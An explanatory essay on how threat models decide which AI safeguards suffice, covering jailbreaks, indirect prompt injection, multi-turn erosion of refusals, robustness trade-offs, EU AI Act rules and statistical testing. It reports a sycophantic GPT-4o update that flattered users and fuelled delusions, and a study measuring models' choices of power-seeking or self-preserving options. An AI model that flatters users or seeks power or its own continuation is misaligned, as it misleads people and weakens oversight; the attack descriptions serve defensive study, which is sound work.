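# Benign and adversarial deployment environments: how the threat model decides which AI safeguards are adequate

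## Threat models and the two kinds of environment

AI safeguards are measures meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use, or limiting who has access. Whether a safeguard is good enough depends in part on the deployment environment, meaning who supplies the system's inputs and why. In a benign environment, people choose inputs without regard to the system's flaws, while in an adversarial environment, someone chooses inputs to make the system fail. The distinction is old in computer security, and it matters for AI because companies now deploy the same model in both environments.

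Suppose a developer builds two products on the same language model. One summarises patients' notes for hospital staff. The other is a public chatbot, and a few of its users want to know how to poison someone. Both products use the same filter, which is meant to block any answer containing a dangerous dose of a medicine. When the developer tests the filter on 10,000 ordinary inputs, it lets a dangerous answer through on ten of them, a failure rate of 0.1 percent.

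The hospital can use that figure to predict how often the filter will fail. If staff summarise 2,000 notes a day and the notes resemble the test inputs, about two summaries a day will contain a dangerous dose that the filter missed. The hospital can then judge whether the clinicians who check summaries are likely to catch them. The figure is of little use for predicting the chatbot's failures, because a user who wants a dangerous answer will reword the request until one version gets through, then reuse that wording and perhaps post it online. From then on, the filter fails on nearly every request that user makes, even though the filter is unchanged. The chatbot's safety depends on how much work it takes to find a failing input, which the developer's test did not measure.

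Anthropic's launch announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. Vetting changes who sends inputs to Mythos, but it doesn't make that environment wholly benign, because someone can steal a verified account.

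### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they know, what they can do and how much effort they can put in. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing the defences of machine-learning systems, lists the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities as its three parts.

The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. Someone attacking a malware detector wants a malicious program to pass as harmless, and there may be no attacker who wants a harmless program flagged as malicious. An attacker targeting the chatbot above wants a usable answer to a forbidden question, so provoking a rude reply doesn't count as success.

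An attacker with white-box access knows the model completely, including its parameters, the numbers set by training. An attacker with black-box access knows nothing about the model's internals and can only send inputs and see the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls intermediate cases gray-box, such as when the attacker knows a model's design but not its parameters. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A defence that survives white-box attacks will also survive black-box attacks, but the reverse does not hold.

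An attacker's capabilities are the actions the attacker can take. Research on image classifiers usually assumes the attacker can change each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount. Attackers of language models may be able to type prompts, plant text where the model will read it, or retrain the model itself.

A threat model should separately state how much time and how many attempts the attacker has. Carlini and colleagues do not list these separately because they want evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who takes whatever time the best attack needs. Few deployed systems face such an adversary, and limits on the attacker can greatly reduce the chance of success. Suppose the chatbot's attacker has no skill and sends requests at random, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of getting through. The chance of at least one success is 2 percent after 20 tries, 63 percent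 after 1,000 and 95 percent after 3,000. A developer who closes accounts after 20 suspicious requests therefore faces a much weaker attacker than one who does not.

Without a threat model, nobody can test a claim that a system is secure, because an attacker with no constraints could rewrite the model's parameters and defeat every defence. Carlini and colleagues also hold attack researchers to the constraints in the defenders' threat model. In their view, an attack outside those constraints may show something important about the system's practical value, but it does not break the defence. The hospital has a threat model too, even if nobody has written it down. It assumes that no one who can put text into the notes wants the summaries to be wrong.

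### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Two kinds of attack on language models are common, and they differ in who the attacker is. In the first, a jailbreak, a user gives the model an input that gets it to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, so once someone finds one, many people can use it for many purposes.

In a prompt injection, the user is honest, but a third party hides instructions in content the model reads for the user, such as a web page, an email or a document. NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection and attributes it to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. NIST compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

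Prompt injection can turn the hospital's benign environment into a mixed one, where the users are honest but an attacker has written some of what the system reads. A summariser that processes only notes by the hospital's staff has little exposure. If the hospital connects it to referral letters from outside, anyone who can send a letter can include instructions to the summariser.

### Satan's computer and Murphy's

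Security engineers drew this distinction long before language models existed. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Anderson and Needham asked why cryptographic protocols so often turn out to be broken. These protocols are short exchanges of messages, often only two to five, by which machines prove their identity or agree on a key. They argued that even such small programs are hard to get right because an opponent on the network can alter messages at will. The designer is in effect programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

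In one of their cases, a large British bank wanted its cash machines to work while the central computer was busy overnight. It stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that the machines could check PINs themselves, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card encoder could write someone else's account number onto his own card, type his own PIN and withdraw the victim's money without breaking the encryption. No number of honest withdrawals would have revealed the flaw, because honest customers do not rewrite their cards.

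Specialists also missed such flaws. A protocol that Denning and Sacco proposed in 1982 let the recipient of a message impersonate its sender, and no one noticed for twelve years. Needham himself designed another protocol with Michael Schroeder, and it took seventeen years before Gavin Lowe found that an opponent could relay messages between two parties while posing as one of them to the other. Anderson and Needham compare this to playing two chess grandmasters by post and relaying each one's moves to the other.

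Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasted the computer in Anderson and Needham's title *Programming Satan's Computer* with "Murphy's" computer, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will. Reliable software has to withstand random errors and mistakes, while secure software has to withstand an intelligent adversary who repeatedly tries to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time.

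*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) sorts AI risks by intent. It assigns accidental and unintended failures, such as wrong medical advice that a user relies on, to safety, and deliberate exploitation to security. Intent is a sensible way to divide responsibilities, but it is a slightly inaccurate guide to what evidence a safeguard needs. A hobbyist who tries to break a chatbot without meaning any harm still searches for inputs that make it fail. Tests on ordinary inputs therefore predict the hobbyist's success no better than a criminal's.

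Harm can also occur in a benign environment. *Exploring the Secondary Risks of Large Language Models* (2025) examines harmful outcomes that follow from ordinary prompts. It counts a prompt as benign if it lies within a set distance of the prompts that ordinary users write, and notes that jailbreaks often lie further out. In one of the situations it formalises, two answers both complete the task and score about equally on safety, but one scores higher on helpfulness, so a risk in that answer carries no penalty. No attacker is involved. The distance criterion leaves a gap, though, because an attacker can also choose an ordinary-looking prompt on which the model fails. An environment is adversarial because of how someone arrived at the input, which the wording alone may not reveal.

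### The argument

The case for letting the threat model decide which safeguards are adequate has five premises.

1. A safeguard's failure rate depends on how inputs are chosen.
2. In a benign environment people choose inputs without regard to the safeguard's flaws, so past failure rates predict future ones.
3. An adaptive attacker, who studies a safeguard and changes the attack to suit it, chooses inputs because they fail.
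4. Today's learned safeguards have failing inputs that an attacker can afford to find.
5. How much failure is tolerable depends on the harm that a failure does.

So evidence that suffices in one environment may not suffice in the other.

The conclusion is worded with "may" because the later premises hold in some cases and not others. If failing inputs exist but finding one takes more resources than any attacker would commit, premise 4 is false for that system, and a good record under ordinary use might be enough. Under premise 5, either environment can need the stronger safeguards. A chatbot that users can trick into writing bad limericks needs little protection even under constant attack. A summariser that omits one allergy in ten thousand may be unacceptable even if all its users are honest.

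### Why the failure rate depends on how inputs are chosen

Premise 1 is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let f(x) be the probability that the safeguard fails on input x, and let q(x) be the share of all inputs that are x. The failure rate is then

R = Σ q(x) · f(x),

summed over all possible inputs. The safeguard determines f and the environment determines q. If f is the same for every input, q makes no difference. Otherwise R can lie anywhere between the lowest and the highest value of f, depending on which inputs arrive. In the hospital example f might be 1 on a thousandth of ordinary inputs and 0 on the rest. Ordinary use then gives a rate of 0.1 percent, and a user who sends only failing inputs gets 100 percent.

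Average and worst-case performance also have to be measured differently. Carlini and colleagues point out that an evaluator can estimate average performance by sampling a few hundred or a few thousand inputs and taking the mean. Measuring worst-case performance requires finding the worst result across everything the attacker may do, which is usually impossible to compute exactly. They give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. An evaluator who runs a million random tests has just under a 0.1 percent chance of seeing even one failure, so the system looks the same as one that never fails. But someone who knows the failing input can make the system fail on the first attempt.

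In practice, f is often very uneven for learned systems. Carlini and colleagues observe that an adversary can often reduce an image classifier's accuracy to the level of random guessing, even when the classifier beats humans on ordinary pictures.

Filters for language models also show a large spread. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested filters on 1,445 prompts covering 12 categories of attack. The LlamaGuard filters judged 97 to 99 percent of the benign prompts correctly but detected only 4.5 to 21.8 percent of the harmful ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, scored 91.2 percent on benign prompts and 82.0 percent on harmful ones. Which filter is more accurate therefore depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, LlamaGuard is correct about 97 to 99 percent of the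 time and Qwen3Guard about 91 percent. If every prompt is harmful, Qwen3Guard's accuracy is higher by about 60 percentage points or more. Part of that reversal comes from counting two different errors together, blocking a harmless request and missing a harmful one, so on its own it supports only the weaker claim that the mix of inputs matters.

Better evidence comes from a single model under one kind of pressure. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), nearly all responses were safe in the opening turns, but the share began to fall around the third or fourth turn and was down to roughly 45 percent by the eleventh. A developer who tested only first messages would have found the safeguard almost perfect. The cause of the decline is less certain. Late in the conversations, an automatic classifier rated the attacking user's messages as safer, yet the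 model's answers did not recover, which suggests that the model's earlier concessions encourage further ones. The paper acknowledges that a message the classifier rates as safe may still pursue the harmful aim indirectly, so accumulated context need not be the only cause. Either explanation supports premise 1, because in both the failure rate depends on what the user chose to send and in what order.

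Developers' own test reports separate these cases. In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card, the report that accompanies a model's release, for the predecessors of the two models above. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics. It gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but it was the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of prompt injection. A single safety score would not have shown that the model had got worse under one way of choosing inputs and better under another.

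Premise 1 has an exception, because some safeguards have no failing inputs of the relevant kind. If the hospital's summariser has no connection to email, no sequence of words will make it send one, and f is zero whatever the environment. Learned safeguards offer no comparable assurance. NIST notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack security proofs of the strongest kind known in cryptography, and that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work. Carlini and colleagues add that proofs of a neural network's robustness generally cover a specific set of examples and do not extend to new inputs.

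If a powerful adversary has tried hard to make a system misbehave and failed, Carlini and colleagues regard that as strong evidence that random variation will not make it misbehave either. Results from adversarial testing can therefore apply to a benign environment, whereas results from ordinary use do not show that a system will withstand attack. Even so, the strongest safeguard available is not necessarily the right one for the hospital. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card that the classifiers on Fable 5.1, the smaller AI systems that screen its use, still block some benign or borderline requests. Carlini and colleagues argue more generally that where attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm, any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs may not be worth accepting.

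## How to tell which environment a system is in

Whether a safeguard is worth the loss in accuracy depends on how likely attacks are, so an organisation has to judge that likelihood before choosing safeguards. Labels such as "internal tool" and "consumer product" are a poor guide. The hospital's summariser is an internal tool, but a stranger can get text into it by sending a referral letter. The five questions below are more useful.

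1. Who can write any part of what the system reads?
2. What would those people gain if the system failed?
3. Can they try again, and can they see what happened?
4. Is there an easier way to get the same thing?
5. Will any of these answers change after launch?

The people who write an AI system's inputs or training data usually outnumber its users. They include people who send in documents, people whose posts become training data and, for an AI agent that browses the web, anyone who owns a page it visits.

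What an attacker stands to gain determines which failures matter. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives the example of a building with face recognition at the door. An intruder gains nothing if the system mistakes him for another stranger, because he needs to pass for a particular person who has access. Defenders can also guess wrongly about what people want, for example by assuming that nobody would bother to get a harmless file flagged as malicious. *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) cites a case in which attackers did this to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal by corrupting the data it learned from.

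Retrying matters because an attacker who finds one mistake can reuse it, as with the chatbot's filter. The attacker may not need to craft special inputs. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a "test set attack", in which someone submits ordinary inputs and hopes that the system gets one wrong.

### What the attacker is free to send

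Gilmer and colleagues criticised well over fifty papers on defending image classifiers for assuming an attacker who receives a random picture and may change it only very slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers had to work under that restriction and found none. They proposed five "action spaces", or sets of inputs an attacker may use, and looked for a realistic example of each.

| Action space | What the attacker may send | Example |
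|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that a person cannot detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any change that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | An advertisement that triggers a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam, or malware that still runs |
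| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

In the pay-per-view case, a pirate wants to stream a fight without being detected by software that compares videos with the copyrighted original. The pirate can crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen. Viewers will notice, but they want the pirate to succeed and will put up with anything that doesn't spoil the fight.

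In the voice assistant example, the attacker is acting against the device's owner. The attacker wants a voicemail or television advertisement to make the device unlock a security system or buy something without anyone in the room becoming suspicious. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that the example assumes the assistant does not confirm the command aloud, since an attacker who didn't mind a spoken confirmation would have little reason to mind an odd-sounding command. If nobody is listening, the attacker can play any sound that triggers the command.

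An attacker's action space depends partly on who else sees or hears the input. A person who types prompts into a chatbot has no audience and can send gibberish, but someone who plants instructions in a shared document may have to hide them from its readers.

A defence tested against the wrong action space can look much stronger than it is. Gilmer and colleagues examined the best defence then available for a classifier of handwritten digits. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break it using small changes to each pixel. When Gilmer and colleagues changed the background freely but left the digit legible, the defended classifier got every image wrong. They also tried a cruder attack, drawing a line across the image at a random angle. This required no knowledge of the model and took a median of six attempts to cause a mistake.

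### Who moves first

The defender's job is also easier if attackers have to commit to a method first, because the defender can then collect examples of it and train a new model on them. Gilmer and colleagues explain that any method that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which a model can learn to handle. Goodfellow's example is the text CAPTCHA, the distorted word that a website shows to keep out automated visitors. The website is the attacker in this case, since it is trying to fool the neural network, and it has to publish its puzzles first. Neural networks have been able to read them since 2013.

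A company that releases a model usually moves first, so attackers can study the model and look for whatever it handles badly. The defence therefore has to hold against methods that nobody has invented yet. Goodfellow calls this version of the problem "extremely difficult".

Attackers and defenders often take turns responding to each other, so the speed of each side's response matters. An email provider that updates its filter every day can block a spammer's new trick soon after it appears. A manufacturer that updates the software in its devices once a year gives attackers up to a year to use any flaw they find. An organisation judging its environment should therefore ask how soon it would notice a new attack and how soon it could ship a fix.

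### Hard cases

A spam filter's environment is adversarial even though most people who write email are honest. Anyone can send a message, spammers earn money when one gets through, and they can test their wording on their own accounts. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) discusses a Proofpoint filter that made testing easier by leaving information in the headers of the emails it processed. Attackers could use that information to build a copy of the filter and look for weaknesses in the copy. Raff and colleagues consider the risk low because other parts of the detection system were still working.

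A modest defence can be enough even against deliberate attacks. Gilmer and colleagues praise an earlier filter for catching words that spammers had deliberately misspelled. It could not stop every attack, but it stopped one that was common at the time. Letting some spam through is tolerable, and losing an important email is worse, so a filter should not block every doubtful message.

In a famous attack on machine learning, researchers put stickers on a stop sign so that an image classifier of the kind a self-driving car might use would misread it. The environment looks adversarial because anyone can reach a road sign and the result could be fatal. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker who wants a crash could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no expertise and works in any light and against every model. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions that should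 have a sign have never had one. A car therefore has to cope with missing signs even when no one is attacking it, and this ability partly protects it against stickers.

The argument holds only if the easier attack gives the attacker everything the harder one would. The next driver would notice a sign lying on the ground, while a few stickers might stay up for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues accept that less noticeable attacks can last longer and are easier to deny. Someone who wants a single crash will probably knock the sign over, but someone who wants to cause many without being caught might prefer the stickers.

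In medical imaging, the threat depends on who the attacker is. Raff and colleagues consider an intruder who alters a scan so that a classifier wrongly reports cancer or misses it. They point out that anyone able to change scans undetected could more easily change the diagnosis in the patient's record. That is a good reply if the attacker is an outsider. But suppose an insurer pays for a treatment only when its own classifier finds the disease in a scan that the clinic uploads. The clinic earns money from a false positive, is authorized to submit scans, and learns from each decision what the classifier accepts. Changing the patient's record would not help the clinic, because the insurer bases its decision on the scan.

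Instead of altering the image, the clinic could take several scans of the same patient and submit the one most likely to pass, which is the test set attack again. A digital signature added by the scanner would reveal tampering but not this selection. The same classifier is in a benign environment when it is used by a doctor who only wants to know what is wrong with the patient.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows how quickly a deployment environment can become adversarial. Within hours of its release on Twitter in 2016, users were getting it to write racist posts. Tay learned from its conversations, so every user could add to its training data. The users gained only amusement, and they could see the results in public and try again. According to Raff and colleagues, Microsoft let the model update itself from live Twitter data without anyone approving the changes. They suggest that staff should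 have selected the data and reviewed each update before it went live. This would have helped against the attack without making the model itself harder to fool, though it would also have made Tay learn more slowly from users.

### The case against paying for robustness

Raff and colleagues argue from cases like these that most organisations have no immediate need for a robust model, meaning one that an outsider cannot reliably force to behave as the outsider wants. Making a model robust can multiply the computation needed for training by 100 to more than 1,000. Robust models also tend to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, because they do not use weak statistical clues that help in normal conditions but are easy for an attacker to exploit.

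They compare the two kinds of model with a simple calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the robust model makes mistakes on attacks only as often as on anything else, and that all mistakes cost the same. Then

ordinary model's error rate = (1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + pA

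robust model's error rate = 1 − A + z

and the robust model makes fewer mistakes only if z is less than pA. If the ordinary model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be more than 94.05 percent accurate. The cost of training comes on top of that.

Goodfellow made a similar comparison using accuracies measured on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The more robust of two defended models was a better choice than an undefended one only if attacks made up at least about 7.1 percent of the inputs. The other defended model was not the best choice at any rate of attack.

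The result changes a great deal if successful attacks cost more than ordinary mistakes. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that they often do. A bank can recover some of the money it lends by mistake, but a fraudster will have moved it to a country that won't cooperate. If a mistake caused by an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the robust model can give up as much as

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

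before it becomes the worse choice. With the same 95 percent accuracy and 1 percent of attacks, that is 8.7 percentage points when k is 10 and nearly 48 points when k is 100. An organisation that has no idea what a successful attack would cost cannot use the calculation to show that robustness isn't worth buying.

Raff and colleagues consider attacks that corrupt training data unrealistic or impractical for the average company, and they think existing privacy techniques can handle most attempts to extract data from a model. White-box attacks, which rely on full knowledge of the model, usually require the attacker to have broken into the company already. The remaining attacks use inputs crafted by people who know little or nothing about the model's internals, and these often fail. In one experiment they cite, such attacks succeeded at most 33 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent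 for attackers with full knowledge.

For the attacks that remain, Raff and colleagues recommend measures outside the model. A company can require a credit card before giving access, which makes repeated attempts more expensive and easier to trace. It can also retrain the model every quarter so that old attacks stop working, or add hand-written rules that are hard to get around. In their most expensive example, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese government tax office's face recognition check and collected $77 million on false invoices. Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person and given them a cryptographic key for signing, rather than spending money on a better face recognition model.

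Raff and colleagues also describe a case in which this approach was not enough. The antivirus company Cylance sold a malware detector that ran on customers' own computers. By taking the product apart, people could learn which text it associated with trusted programs and add that text to malware. An attacker with a copy could work on it in private, so neither a credit card check nor a limit on attempts would have helped. They conclude that a more robust model was one of the few workable remedies.

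Their estimate of how rare attacks are is less reliable than their advice about remedies. They leave Tay out of their case studies because people attacked it by hand, without using machine learning to construct the attack. Mink and colleagues include Tay among real attacks on machine-learning systems, along with the attack on VirusTotal and one in which people evaded face recognition at the Chinese payments company Ant Group to impersonate its customers. The broader count is more useful to an organisation deciding how to protect itself, because the damage is the same however the attacker found the input.

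Organisations may also fail to notice attacks. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through a freelancing website. Almost none had considered testing their models against attacks before release, and none reported monitoring for them afterwards. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but if a company doesn't look for attacks, finding none is weak evidence that none occurred.

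Attacks also take more effort against some systems than others. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that Twitter users had used to fool Not Hotdog, a phone app that checks whether a photograph contains a hot dog. The users apparently had no special expertise and had photographed things like a granola bar and a traffic cone. Anyone who can write a sentence can likewise try to jailbreak a chatbot.

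### Attackers who arrive later

The calculation treats p as fixed, but p can change because attackers choose their targets. Goodfellow mentions in passing that more vulnerable models may be attacked more often. A system also becomes more attractive to attackers as people trust it with more money or more important decisions, so an organisation that measures p in a product's first month does so when the product is least attractive to them.

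Suppose making a 95 percent accurate model robust to attacks would lower its accuracy by three percentage points. If all mistakes are equally bad, the robust version is better once attacks exceed about 3.2 percent of inputs. At launch the share might be 0.1 percent, so the ordinary model is clearly the right choice. Then someone finds an input that fools the model and automates the attack, and within a day attacks make up 10 percent of inputs. The company now needs the robust model but may take months to build it.

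Raff and colleagues accept much of this. They expect that as companies improve their ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in, and they advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans. They consider robustness already urgent for some organisations. Governments face hostile states with enormous resources, banks are under continuous attack because the rewards are high, and companies that supply models to other companies can expose all their customers at once. Hospitals, in their account, have so far seen few attacks of this kind because criminals can make money more easily with ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. The hospital's summariser is therefore protected only while ransomware remains more profitable than attacking the model.

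Random audits can show whether a system's environment is changing. Raff and colleagues recommend that every organisation regularly check a random sample of its model's predictions by hand, partly to put an upper limit on p, the proportion of inputs that are attacks. If 300 randomly chosen inputs contain no attacks, the organisation can be 95 percent confident that p is below 1 percent. This result holds only for the period of the audit and only if the reviewers can recognise an attack. It is also of little use where a single successful attack would be a disaster, because a sample that small will probably miss a rare attack.

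### Misuse and attack in EU law

The European Union's AI Act makes a related distinction by placing its strictest requirements for permitted systems on those it classes as high-risk. The high-risk examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts job applications, scores people's credit or assists in robotic surgery, but not spam filters.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act, on risk management, requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate the risks of both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" (European Commission, *Article 9*). The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers must also test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are set in advance and suit the intended purpose, and thresholds of this kind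 fit a benign environment well.

Article 15 has separate requirements for errors and attacks. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people. They must also be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance, including by corrupting training data or designing inputs to make a model fail. Protection against these attacks has to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so providers have to form some view of who might attack.

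Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read Article 15's paragraphs on robustness and cybersecurity as separating unintentional causes from intentional ones. They call this division artificial because the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act treats both as matters of cybersecurity, and a certificate under that law can count as proof of compliance with Article 15.

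Authorised users who abuse a system are hard to classify. The clinic that selects its most promising scan is an authorised user, so it may not literally be an "unauthorised third party", and its behaviour might instead be foreseeable misuse. Nolte and colleagues think jailbreaks fit better under cybersecurity, although the person responsible is often an ordinary customer.

The classification affects how much a provider has to do. Recital 65, an explanatory passage that precedes the Act's articles, says providers should not need to give a system specific additional training to deal with foreseeable misuse, though it encourages them to consider it. It makes no such allowance for attacks. Recitals are not strictly binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

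Neither article binds anyone yet. Both were postponed by an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

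The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Article 55 already requires providers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing. For high-risk systems, the details of compliance will come largely from technical standards, which European standards bodies were supposed to deliver in 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the one on cybersecurity.

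## What testing can show when nobody is attacking

A provider that must keep a system's failures below a set threshold needs to know how many tests would show that it has. When nobody is attacking, the provider can use statistics to calculate a usable number. Premise 2, that past failure rates predict future ones in a benign environment, depends on that calculation and holds only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

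### The rule of three

Suppose the hospital replaces its filter, and the new one lets no dangerous answer through in 10,000 test notes. The true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. If the test notes are an independent and representative sample of the notes that staff will summarise, the chance that n tests in a row find no failure is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the highest rate that remains plausible after a clean run is the one that would produce such a run only 5 percent of the time:

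(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is approximately −p when p is small. The result is called the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It also gives the 1 percent limit for a clean audit of 300 inputs. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note on early medical trials, gives a formula for other confidence levels. At 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

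After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03 percent. A hospital that summarises 2,000 notes a day might then see up to four dangerous summaries a week, which the clinicians who check them can probably cope with. A chatbot with the same test result and a billion requests a day might produce up to 300,000 failures a day. Both figures are upper limits, and a filter that never fails would also pass all 10,000 tests. But the chatbot's developer would need three billion clean tests to bring the upper limit down to one failure a day.

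Tests provide less evidence if they resemble one another. If the hospital made its 10,000 test notes by rewording 100 real ones, the result might be worth little more than 100 independent tests, which would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 percent.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Few developers can run three billion tests before a release, but they can learn more from each test. A tester usually sends an input once and records whether the answer was acceptable. But language models choose their words partly at random, so an input that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of a harmful answer the input's elicitation probability. An input that fails one time in a hundred will usually pass a single test, and so will one that fails one time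 in a billion, but the first is a much more serious warning.

Jones and colleagues estimate this probability for each of several hundred test inputs. They either send the same input many times or read off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. They then fit a curve to the ten highest values and ignore the rest, because much of the risk in a large deployment comes from a few unusually bad inputs. The shape of the curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one input in n reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n,

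−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

where the ten highest values determine C and k. This is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so forecasting means extending the line.

Suppose one test input in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01 percent, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1 percent. If Q is the elicitation probability, −ln Q falls by a quarter between those two points, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter each time the number of inputs grows tenfold, the worst of 100,000 inputs will have an elicitation probability of about 2 percent, and the worst of a billion about 29 percent. A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test inputs once would very probably have seen no failure.

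In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples of these requests to forecast how bad the worst request would be in much larger samples. Forecasts for 90,000 requests based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell-shaped curve to all the inputs. A forecast that is too low may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

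The requests asked for harmful information, but nobody changed them in response to the model's answers, so the experiment statistically resembled a benign environment. A second experiment was closer to honest use. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a job such as sales or medical assistance. They gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option would gain it power, keep it running or copy it elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues caution that the questions were few and artificial, and that a model's choices may not match its behaviour in ordinary conversation.

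A deployment can be risky even when each input is very unlikely to cause harm. If each of 100,000 inputs has a one in 20,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99 percent. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and were typically off by about a factor of twenty when they started from 1,000 inputs.

A factor of ten or twenty is a large error, but a developer can still use such a forecast to tell whether to expect a handful of failures or thousands. The assumptions are a bigger concern. The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, but a billion requests is a million times more than 1,000 tests. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but checking would require generating the billion requests. They also assume that deployment inputs come from the same distribution as test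 inputs. Attackers deliberately break that assumption when they search for rare failures, and honest users can break it too.

### Why clean tests can mislead

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns against concluding from a trial with no recorded side effects that a treatment is safe. It advises readers to ask how many patients the trial covered and for how long, and how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The thoroughness of the search changes the arithmetic directly. If testers recognise only a share d of the failures that occur, the rule of three becomes

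p ≈ 3/(d · n).

Testers who miss half of all failures need twice as many clean tests to establish the same limit on the failure rate. If they cannot recognise failures at all, d is zero and no number of clean tests can establish a limit.

OpenAI came close to that situation in April 2025. An update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

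The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the company's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI launched the update anyway because the trial users had responded well.

The users' approval was poor evidence because people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI had also started training the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes probably pushed the model towards agreeing with people. It then took the same kind of approval as a sign that the training had worked. More users in the trial would have made the result look more certain without making the fault easier to see.

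Tests against attackers did not help either. The safety tests that could block an OpenAI launch dealt mostly with malicious users trying to cause harm directly. Carlini and colleagues draw reassurance from a failed attack, but such an attack tests only for the kind of failure the attackers were trying to cause.

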